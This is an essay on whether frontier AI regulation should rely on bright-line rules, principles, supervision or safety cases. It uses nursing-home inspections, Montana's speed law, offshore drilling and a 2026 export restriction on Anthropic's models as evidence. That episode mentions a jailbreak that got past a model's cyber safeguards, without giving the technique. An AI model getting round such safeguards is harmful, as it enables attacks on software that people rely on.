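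To find out, Braithwaite and Braithwaite sent an experienced nurse to inspect 50 nursing homes in New South Wales and Victoria at the same time as the official team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team weren't allowed to discuss their ratings during the visit. For each of the 31 requirements, they separately recorded whether the home had met it, needed to take action, or needed to take urgent action. The nurse and the team then compared results and could change their ratings, first after talking to each other and again after hearing the home's response. Braithwaite and Braithwaite asked the nurses to favour homes with problems, since there would be more to disagree about. The homes in the sample met 18 requirements on average, against 23 for Australian homes generally.

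The reliability coefficient for the homes' total scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.93 before the nurse and the team talked and 0.96 afterwards. Agreement was high even on the requirement for a homelike environment, where they gave the same rating in 88% of homes before talking and 94% after.

American inspectors had far more specific rules, with over 500 federal requirements by 1986. Braithwaite and Braithwaite compared their own results with three earlier American studies in which two teams inspected the same homes:

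| Place | Homes | Time between the two visits | Overlap in the breaches cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | 8% |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | 58% |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | 25% of the first team's citations |

Changes in the homes between visits don't seem to explain the low figures. Homes normally fix some problems after an inspection, so the second team should find fewer. But the second team found twice as many in Tennessee. It also found more in Wisconsin, where an internal government memorandum concluded that most of those problems had existed during the first visit.

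### Why the longer list did worse

Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections in the two countries, and they think the American inspectors had too much to check. Most had more than a thousand state and federal requirements to cover. Inspectors in some states had forgotten that certain requirements existed. One inspector in the Midwest said that colleagues repeatedly used about a tenth of the state's list and never used most of the rest. What a team found also depended on who was in it. A pharmacist, for example, would find problems with the pharmacy.

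In practice, inspectors formed a general impression of what was wrong with a home and then searched the list of rules for something to cite. A home that tied residents to their chairs without good reason might be breaking rules on restraint, freedom of movement, residents' choices and doctors' orders. One team might cite all four and another only one for the same conduct. The team leader then marked the remaining rules as met, usually without reading them.

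An Australian team could discuss all 31 requirements one at a time. It listed the positive and negative evidence for each and had to collect more if it didn't have enough. It also had to explain every rating, including the good ones, to the home's managers, which made it difficult to pass a home on a requirement nobody had checked.

The Americans' detailed instructions for collecting evidence created more trouble. Inspectors ran out of time and completed the later parts of a form carelessly. Until 1990 they had to choose residents at random, but some deliberately included a resident who looked neglected, or one they had already chatted to over lunch. Four nurses once spent 37 minutes arguing about whether group therapy counted as physical therapy for the sample. Managers also learned what inspectors would count, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite write that managers would wheel sleeping residents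 into activities if inspectors were counting participants.

### How far to trust the comparison

The authors acknowledge that their conclusion about the two countries could be wrong. All the studies were small and had flaws. In their own study, a single nurse checked each team, though they think this made agreement less likely, because one person misses more than two or three would.

The American 8% and the Australian 88% for a homelike environment don't measure the same thing. The American percentages count only breaches that at least one team cited, while the Australian percentages for single requirements also count the times when both sides were satisfied. If the Wisconsin teams had 500 requirements to check in each of the 20 homes, there would be 10,000 judgements to compare. Between them the teams cited 437 breaches and disagreed about roughly 400, so they would have agreed on about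 96% of all judgements, which is higher than the Australian 88%. That wouldn't show that the American system is reliable, since nearly all the agreement would be about requirements that both teams had passed, perhaps without checking. The better evidence for the Australian system is that the nurses and the teams agreed about failures as often as they agreed about passes.

They also came from the same state each time. Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspect that inspectors in different Australian states applied the 31 requirements quite differently. AI oversight could have the same problem, since California, New York, Illinois and the EU could each interpret a broad duty consistently and still disagree with one another.

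Inspectors can agree with each other and still be wrong, for example when two of them take a quick look and both miss a problem. American inspectors had to watch staff hand out medicines and count the errors, and they often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors had no such procedure and consistently missed the problem. This is an important exception to the general result, because counting medication errors is about as close to a bright-line check as anything in the study.

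### What it means for a short list

The study compares a long list with a short one at least as much as it compares rules with principles. Many of the American requirements weren't bright lines. Braithwaite and Braithwaite complain that officials often tried to fix one vague term by replacing it with three. Kaplow distinguishes how complicated a law is from whether officials settle its meaning before or after people act. The American requirements were complicated and settled in advance. A list of 20 bright lines for AI developers would also be settled in advance, but it would be shorter than the Australian list, and an auditor could report on every item.

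Some American evidence suggests that a short list helps. Researchers in Wisconsin wrote their own measure of nursing-home quality with just 11 criteria. Five pairs of professionals tested it in nine homes, and its reliability coefficient was 0.78. The scores had little relation to the number of breaches that government inspectors had found in the same homes.

A short list of rules may not stay short. American nursing-home rules started out broad, but the industry complained that inspectors were inconsistent, and consumer groups complained that the rules were too vague to enforce. Lawyers, scientists and legislators mostly agreed, so officials kept splitting each requirement into narrower ones. Officials cut the federal list to 357 requirements in 1986, but a law Congress passed the following year led to many more. The complaints from the industry and consumer groups were very similar to the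 arguments for bright lines in AI.

Even a single bright line can be enforced inconsistently if it doesn't fit its purpose. In Chicago, the regulations didn't allow a man and a woman in adjoining rooms to share a toilet. Braithwaite and Braithwaite saw an inspector find a nursing home breaking this rule, although neither resident could use the toilet and both would have been upset by a move. He let it go, but warned the managers that the next inspector might not. The facts and the meaning of the rule were clear, but he thought enforcing it would be silly. If a rule required developers to encrypt model weights, inspectors could similarly differ over whether to enforce it against a developer that was about to publish its weights.

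The study also offers some support for principles, because it shows that inspectors can apply a word like "dignity" consistently if they have a manageable number of requirements and have to talk through each one. But the Australians had other advantages. Nearly all the directors of nursing (93%) had taken a course on the requirements, and inspectors could ask residents whether they liked the food or felt they had enough privacy. The staff of six AI companies could easily take a course too, but nobody can tell an inspector from experience whether a developer has reduced the chance of a future catastrophe to an "acceptable" level. The Australian approach looks more promising for questions such as whether employees feel able to report safety problems, because an inspector can ask them.

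### Later evidence from the Netherlands

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between the two countries, but Dutch researchers have tested parts of the explanation. In *Evaluating instruments for regulation of health care in the Netherlands*, Tuijn, Robben and colleagues (2011) compared a loosely structured inspection method with a highly structured one. Inspectors who used the loose method discussed very different topics from one visit to the next, and sometimes failed to raise a warning sign that was already in the data. That counts against giving inspectors broad discretion, as Braithwaite and Braithwaite had recommended. But the structured method had problems too, because the same rating could mean different things.

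The Dutch form for inspecting nursing homes looked precise but left a lot undecided. It listed eight signs of risk for pressure ulcers. If an inspector ticked one of them, the home could get a rating of "slight risk", so the rating had at least eight possible meanings. Inspectors could also give that rating for reasons that weren't on the form.

In *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments*, Tuijn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2014) tried to improve the form by rewording the signs of risk and making inspectors go through them before giving a rating. They then randomly assigned 25 inspectors to the old form or the new one and asked them to rate 16 written cases (one inspector dropped out). The new form didn't make the inspectors' ratings more consistent or bring them closer to the ratings that three former inspectors had agreed were correct.

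A meeting worked better. Fifteen inspectors had to agree on how to rank a set of cases from least to most serious, with half an hour for each topic. When they later rated similar cases alone, using the old form, their reliability coefficient was 0.59, the highest in the study. The researchers also calculated that using more inspectors for each case would improve consistency and accuracy.

This was a small experiment with written cases, and the inspectors who came to the meeting may have been keener than those who didn't. The cases were also all moderately serious, which made them hard to tell apart. Still, the result fits what happened in Australia, where inspectors routinely talked through their ratings. For any requirement that takes judgement, an AI regulator might get more consistent results by paying two auditors to compare notes than by rewriting the requirement again.

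## Do bright lines limit officials' discretion, and is that desirable?

Critics of discretion have three separate worries. Officials may treat similar companies differently for no good reason, since even conscientious inspectors can read the same duty differently. Officials may also deliberately reward political friends and punish opponents. Finally, a duty may be so vague that a company can't tell how to obey it, however fair the officials are. Specific rules help most with vagueness, but they do less about unequal treatment and political punishment because officials still choose where to use their powers.

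### Montana's speed law

Montana relied on a "reasonable and prudent" speed rule from 1955 to 1974, and again from 1995, according to the radio station KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*. The Montana Supreme Court ended it in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour. It was daylight, the road was dry and there was hardly any traffic. But the road was narrow, with hills, curves, occasional frost heaves and no shoulders. The officer ticketed Stanko, and two juries in turn convicted him.

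The officer thought 85 was too fast but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The state's attorney general couldn't give the court a number either. When asked how fast someone could legally drive a new car on a clear, dry interstate, he said it depended on the place and ultimately on an officer's discretion. The approximately 190 officers on the road had no guidelines on the speed at which a violation began.

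The court struck down the speed provision by four votes to three, holding that drivers couldn't know when they were breaking the law and that the legislature had left a basic policy question to "policemen, judges, and juries". The statute listed factors to consider, such as traffic, brakes and the view ahead, but not how to weigh them. The court regarded calculating the sight and stopping distances needed to find a safe speed as a job for highway engineers, who could then post the speed on a sign.

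The dissenters had a reasonable case. Chief Justice Turnage observed that Montanans had apparently understood the law for 43 years. Justice Regnier thought 85 miles per hour was clearly too fast for that road, because the officer had testified that Stanko couldn't have stopped for an obstruction just over a hill. A vague law can still clearly prohibit some conduct, and the judges disagreed about whether this one clearly prohibited Stanko's.

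The ruling covered only speed, so prosecutors could still charge people with reckless driving. The legislature adopted numerical limits the following year, KMPT reports. A later version of the statute, the Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, sets limits of 70 miles per hour by day and 65 by night on ordinary highways. It also requires people to drive at a "reasonable and prudent" speed even when they are under those limits. Montana therefore ended up with both numerical limits and a general standard, and a driver doing 65 in fog can still break the law.

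Stanko faced a criminal charge, and American courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation, particularly when the penalties are civil. The US Supreme Court gave one reason in *Hoffman Estates* (1982), which is that businesses can study the law in advance and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. A duty to keep "adequate" cybersecurity would probably survive a challenge like Stanko's. But if a developer asked what "adequate" means, the regulator might be no more able to give a specific answer than the attorney general was in Stanko's case.

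### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 raised all three worries. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards to stop people using its hacking abilities. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

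According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The immediate cause was a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon researchers had found in Fable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

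Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. The department has often sent these letters to semiconductor firms, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. He cited two legal grounds, which lawyers at Mayer Brown examine in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*:

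- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither ground fit the order easily. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet involves an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive answers to their prompts, not the model's weights or code. Companies had read Commerce's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 as leaving remote access to software uncontrolled. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by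 training their own models on its answers. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible but calls the letter "standardless".

The department published no criterion for the restriction. Lutnick mentioned the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*) but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary (The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). On 18 June, four members of Congress asked him in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) what criteria he had applied, whether the department had tested every developer's models against them, and what would get the restriction lifted. The four included Obernolte and Lieu, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

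*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 on 26 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), he lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time. It had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report malicious activity.

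Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter contained no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or appeal. Other developers had even less guidance. Hoefer (2026) warns in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that one-off decisions like this can accumulate into something like a rule that nobody wrote or debated.

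### Unequal treatment or political punishment?

The government treated OpenAI more gently. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners but didn't order it to. This difference could be fair if Sacks is right that Anthropic refused a similar request. A senior official quoted by Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also blamed Anthropic's response to the government's concerns. But in that case the restriction would have depended partly on Anthropic's cooperation, as well as on what its model could do, and developers could not have learned that from any published rule.

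The June order followed a dispute earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved Fable's release beforehand. An administration that wanted to punish the company could have withheld that approval.

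Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He confirmed that other departments hadn't formally reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026). None of this establishes the motive, but with a published test, outsiders could have compared Fable's results with GPT-5.5's and seen whether the two models were treated differently because one was more dangerous.

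### What a stated line would have changed

Lutnick's order was a bright line, since an inspector could easily check whether a foreign national had used Fable without a licence. It did not restrain Lutnick, because he wrote it himself, for one company, after the model was on sale. A specific rule limits officials only if it exists before they act and applies to every company in the same position.

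Suppose a published rule had required developers to withdraw any model that could write working attacks on more than five of 100 secret software flaws in a government test. (The numbers are invented.) Officials could have tested Fable before its release and run the same test on GPT-5.5, and any dispute would have been about the results. If both models had failed, their developers would have had to withdraw both. Anthropic warned that applying the government's apparent standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Officials are less likely to set an unreasonable limit if they have to impose it on the whole industry.

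A general rule can still leave officials wide discretion if most companies break it. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If so, a ban on releasing any model with a known jailbreak would be clear, but every developer would probably violate it. Officials could then enforce it only against companies they disliked, much as police can choose which drivers to stop on a road where everybody speeds.

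A stated line also does not restrain officials who can reach the same result another way. Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lutnick imposed a licence requirement anyway, using a different law. Mondaq suggests that Commerce could publish an export control with technical thresholds, so that developers would know what concerned it. But unless Congress also restricted the use of private letters, Commerce could still send one to a company below the threshold.

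### The argument for discretion

If Amazon's discovery had been as serious as Sacks claimed, months of public rulemaking would have been far too slow. A legislature can't list in advance every jailbreak or every dangerous ability a new model might have.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Wills argues for supervision, which gives officials wide powers to collect information and considerable discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors, for example, read internal documents, interview employees and examine new products before launch. An AI supervisor could begin with informal advice, ask for changes if it found a problem, and delay a release if the danger was serious. It would learn as it went, without having to write rigid rules while experts still understand the risks poorly.

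*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a LessWrong essay that builds on Wills's work, adds that companies can game predictable reporting requirements more easily than an inspector who may ask for anything. It also argues that the worst risks may arise inside a company between releases, when periodic inspections could miss them. Close supervision is affordable because there are few frontier developers. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, six AI developers would need 90 to 120 supervisors.

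The fuller paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervision is warranted only if no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. It concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

This is more convincing for some duties than for others. Deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release probably requires discretion, because nobody knows in advance what testers will find. But a deadline can get companies to report stolen weights promptly without officials having to use discretion. Effective supervision also depends on hiring capable staff, and Wills accepts that governments often won't match the industry's salaries. He lists arbitrary decisions, uncertainty for companies and excessive deference to the industry among the drawbacks.

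Even his scheme begins with a bright line. The law could prohibit training a model with more than a certain amount of compute unless the developer submits to supervision.

The June episode is weak evidence against this kind of supervision. Officials had helped test Fable before its release, but a cabinet secretary then restricted it with a private letter under a law written for exports. A permanent supervisor with its own staff involved in the company's decision-making might have settled the dispute earlier, or at least known which account of the jailbreak was right.

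### A procedure for stopping a model

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for a "fair and clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict, or pause" deployment. The government could use it when a developer violates clear standards or when a model poses "substantial risks to public safety".

ARI calls this approach "rules-based", but "substantial risks" is a principle, and Lutnick could have claimed that Fable posed such risks. Any restraint on officials would have to come from the clear standards and the required procedure. Even if the final decision can't be a bright line, bright-line rules can require officials to give written reasons, disclose evidence, allow time for repairs and hear an appeal.

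Written reasons and evidence would probably have made the biggest difference in June. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. An expiry date would have mattered less, because the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would last 45 days and the restriction on Fable ended after 18.

Anthropic has also asked for a statutory procedure, and its draft bill would require a judge to apply the bill's casualty and damage levels. The company has an obvious interest in making itself harder to shut down. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models days before Lutnick used such a power against him.

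Wills and ARI both want officials to be able to stop a model, but they disagree more about timing. Wills would let supervisors build expertise before the government writes rigid rules, whereas ARI wants mandatory standards that a model must meet before the public can use it.

### Where discretion goes when the text is fixed

The drafter of a bright-line rule has to choose its number and, with so few frontier developers, can see which companies each number would catch. A legislator could choose a revenue threshold, for example, because it spares a particular well-funded laboratory with few customers. The drafter may also know less than an official who acts later. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that a frontier model's capabilities may be hard to predict before development and may stay unknown afterwards. But a legislature normally votes on its threshold in public,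 so the companies and their critics can challenge it before it takes effect.

Bright lines also shift officials' discretion to exemptions. The June order covered every foreign national, and two weeks later Commerce decided which organisations could regain access to Mythos. If Commerce had published the conditions for becoming a "trusted partner", any organisation that met them could have applied.

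Officials also choose whom to pursue. As of July 2026, Kessler's bureau had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a CSIS count cited by S&P Global. Congress could reduce this kind of choice in AI by requiring the regulator to inspect every covered developer each year, which is practical when there are only about six.

Precise rules about what a law covers don't limit the powers it gives officials. The AI Kill Switch Act sets numerical thresholds for coverage, but as Asianet Newsable describes the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm.

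### Vague mandates after *Loper Bright*

Recent court decisions have made vague laws riskier for American regulators. For 40 years, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can still consider an agency's views. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Court held that trial judges in civil enforcement cases aren't generally bound by an agency's reading of a statute.

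Congress can still give an agency discretion. In *Loper Bright*, the Court acknowledged that some statutes do this with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", and said a judge should then check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a broad grant of power because Congress had provided enough guidance.

Suppose a law requires developers to keep "adequate" security, and an agency interprets this to mean 256-bit encryption. A developer could persuade a judge that "adequate" means something weaker. The agency's requirement would be harder to challenge if Congress had expressly told it to set a minimum encryption strength, and harder still if Congress had written the number into the law. A vague mandate may therefore give discretion to judges instead of the agency, and judges are unlikely to know more about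 AI security than the agency does.

Export controls are largely a separate case. *Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Courts can still hear some claims of that kind, but the exemption makes them harder to win. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the customer sued.

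## Is a fixed rule harder to talk past than a safety case?

A developer that has to argue that its model is safe has several advantages over the official who reads the argument. It writes the safety case, so it chooses which claim to defend and which dangers to discuss. It also ran the tests and knows which ones it didn't run. It probably employs more people who understand the model than the regulator does. If the official misses a flaw in the argument, the developer releases the model, and everyone involved can point to a document in which the developer argued that it was safe. Putting the burden of proof on the developer therefore protects the public only if the official can recognise a flawed safety case.

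A bright line leaves a company less to argue about than a safety case does. However well the company describes its security culture, 128-bit encryption won't meet a 256-bit requirement. There is good evidence that safety cases can become a substitute for safety. Whether fixed rules do better is less clear, because companies can influence what the rules say, or pass the required test and carry on as before.

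### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the accident and reported his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which the UK government published.

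The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the Nimrod's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to an extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website.

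Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the Nimrod safety case hadn't properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230. It didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire started, although leaking fuel could reach 400-degree pipes there. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in the work, and very few knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

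BAE doesn't seem to have needed a brilliant argument. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. The Nimrod is therefore better evidence that a safety case can reassure people who already want reassurance than that a company can outwit a sceptical regulator.

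A bright-line rule against signing off a safety case with unresolved hazards would have stopped the meeting that afternoon, and a clerk could have enforced it. But BAE could then have recorded the hazards as resolved without fixing them. A rule requiring fire suppression wherever fuel could reach very hot pipes would have dealt with the actual danger, but the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s hadn't alarmed anyone enough to write one.

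Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases, including faults that people usually associate with fixed rules. Authors wrote the cases mainly to comply and followed a mechanical format, and auditors checked the process rather than the substance. Railway witnesses had told Lord Cullen much the same after the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London.

Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the armed forces to keep them. He recommended making them shorter, giving crews and engineers a major role in writing them, and renaming them "risk cases" so that writers wouldn't start by assuming safety. The Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) reports that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name. The authority, which the government set up after the review, still found that safety cases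 were "all too often" stores of evidence with no argument connecting it, according to its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that having to argue that a system is safe makes people tend to look for supporting evidence and neglect the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias (*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, 2011). Hobbs writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias.

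*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists a related criticism from Leveson, that developers often try to provide assurance after the fact. By then a serious flaw may be very expensive to fix. The likely result is what Haddon-Cave, borrowing a term from the engineer Tim Kelly, calls an "apologetic safety case", in which the developer admits that something doesn't quite work and explains why that is acceptable instead of redesigning the system. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and do little to make the system safe.

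In the mailing-list discussion *The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) argued that a company following a required process avoids confirmation bias, because it doesn't choose what information to give the regulator. This is right about the choice of evidence, but many required processes still involve judgement. An engineer who has to run 50 specified tests might dismiss one bad result as an instrument fault. The people who write the rules can also be biased, although they usually aren't selling the product.

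Peter Wilkinson, a former British offshore regulator who also helped design Australia's system, accepts that confirmation bias is a problem. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he replies that this is why both countries rely so heavily on regulators to challenge safety cases. He also points out that fixed rules rest on a similar assumption: "follow these rules and you will be safe".

### Secret documents and adjustable sums

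After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, some American officials and experts wanted to copy Britain's offshore safety cases. Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued against this in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011). She objected to both the secrecy of the British system and the calculations it relied on.

British operators must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, they have to adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Steinzor reports that official guidance valued a life at £1 million and generally multiplied this by six when judging cost. (Elsewhere she treats £1 million as the limit, which would be much more lenient.)

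Suppose a new fire wall would cost £12 million. The operator has to build it if it estimates that the wall would save three lives, at £4 million per life, but can refuse if it estimates only one, at £12 million. The decision therefore depends on the operator's own forecast, which may be buried in a long document. One consultant put the typical length for a medium-sized North Sea platform at 390 to 610 pages.

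A rule requiring a fire wall on every platform would remove this opportunity to adjust the estimate, but it would also force some operators to build walls where hardly anyone worked.

Only the company, its consultants, officials and, in limited circumstances, a workers' representative could read a full British safety case. Academics and campaigners therefore couldn't find mistakes that the regulator had missed. By contrast, American pollution permits are public. A government could reduce this problem by requiring companies to publish their safety cases with sensitive details removed.

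Steinzor's main evidence of neglect comes from Britain's own regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, which inspected 100 offshore installations and published its findings in 2007. The physical condition of the plant was "poor" at more than half of them. Of the tests on ventilation systems meant to keep smoke and gas out of workers' refuges, 64% ended in some degree of failure. Managers relied too much on theoretical risk assessments to make up for worn-out equipment, which is very close to talking their way past a safety requirement.

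The inspectors also found that many of the performance standards in operators' safety systems were too generic to measure. They wanted standards such as maximum closing times for valves and maximum leak rates. These are bright lines, even though they belong inside a safety-case regime. The audit also counts partly in the regime's favour, since the regulator inspected the equipment and published its findings.

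### Did safety cases work in the North Sea?

Britain adopted offshore safety cases after its earlier approach had failed. In July 1988, explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and killed 167 people. Officials had inspected it weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, found the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". He also criticised the regulations. According to a passage quoted by the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, many were out of date and imposed "solutions rather than objectives", and compliance could take priority over wider safety. Wilkinson says Cullen still wanted some prescriptive rules alongside safety cases.

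After the disaster, companies checked the position of 400 emergency shutdown valves and moved 150 of them by November 1991, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. These changes can't be credited entirely to safety cases, because the government had issued specific regulations on emergency pipeline valves in 1989 and didn't introduce the safety case regulations until 1992.

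The regulator accepted many of the first safety cases on the basis of work still to come, because operators couldn't finish all the necessary improvements before the deadline of 30 November 1995, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. That may have been sensible, but it meant accepting companies' promises as part of the evidence.

Supporters often point out that Britain had no comparable offshore disaster in the following two decades. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. If the old system would have produced one such disaster every 25 years on average, the chance of getting from 1988 to 2010 without another under that system would have been e^(−22/25), or about 41%.

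Injury figures don't settle the question either. Steinzor reproduces data from the International Association of Drilling Contractors, a trade association, which give these totals for 2007 to 2009:

| | US waters | European waters |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 113 million | 106 million |
| Recordable injuries and deaths | 651 | 505 |
| Injuries requiring time off work | 108 | 171 |
| Deaths | 5 | 1 |

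Europe had fewer injuries overall and fewer deaths, but more injuries that kept people off work. Companies submitted the figures voluntarily, and nobody audited them. The European figures cover more than Britain, and the data stop just before Deepwater Horizon. Steinzor and Wilkinson agree that ordinary injuries are a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe, because a platform can have few slips and falls while its emergency equipment rusts.

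Leveson has claimed that some industries using safety cases, including offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replies that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data don't support it. He quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards, but mixed views on whether they improved safety culture. Because the review reports the opinions of people in the industry, it doesn't show how many accidents safety cases prevented. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, like Buhl and colleagues, find little empirical evidence on the benefits of safety cases, and they consider several of the objections plausible.

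### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The United States mainly used prescriptive rules offshore, so advocates of safety cases often cite the disaster as evidence against bright lines. Hopkins notes in *Explaining “Safety Case”* that the presidential commission on the disaster criticised the prescriptive system at length and strongly recommended an approach similar to the North Sea's.

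The rules missed some of the decisions that mattered most, and a company can comply fully with rules that leave out a dangerous step. Steinzor quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that inspectors mainly checked hardware, while investigators were finding poor decisions and misread tests. In its 2011 report, *Deep Water*, the commission pointed out that no federal regulation required the pressure test that the crew misinterpreted, or explained how to run it.

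But the American regulator was also weak. Steinzor reports that it had only about 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities, and that investigators considered it a captive of the oil industry. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) gives a ratio of one inspector to 56 installations in the United States, compared with about one to three in Britain. Better-staffed inspectors might have made the prescriptive system work, or at least noticed what was missing from it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* therefore called for more money and authority for regulators and opposed the move to safety cases. (Steinzor was the organisation's president.)

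Another weakness of fixed rules is that a company can meet a requirement to have a plan without writing a useful one. The law required BP to have an oil spill response plan. According to an Associated Press investigation that Steinzor cites, BP's plan discussed the effects of a spill on walruses, which don't live in the Gulf of Mexico, and listed a dead man among the experts to consult. The safety plans that most frontier AI laws require could be just as useless.

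### AI safety cases so far

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare the research behind such plans with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They conclude that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method.

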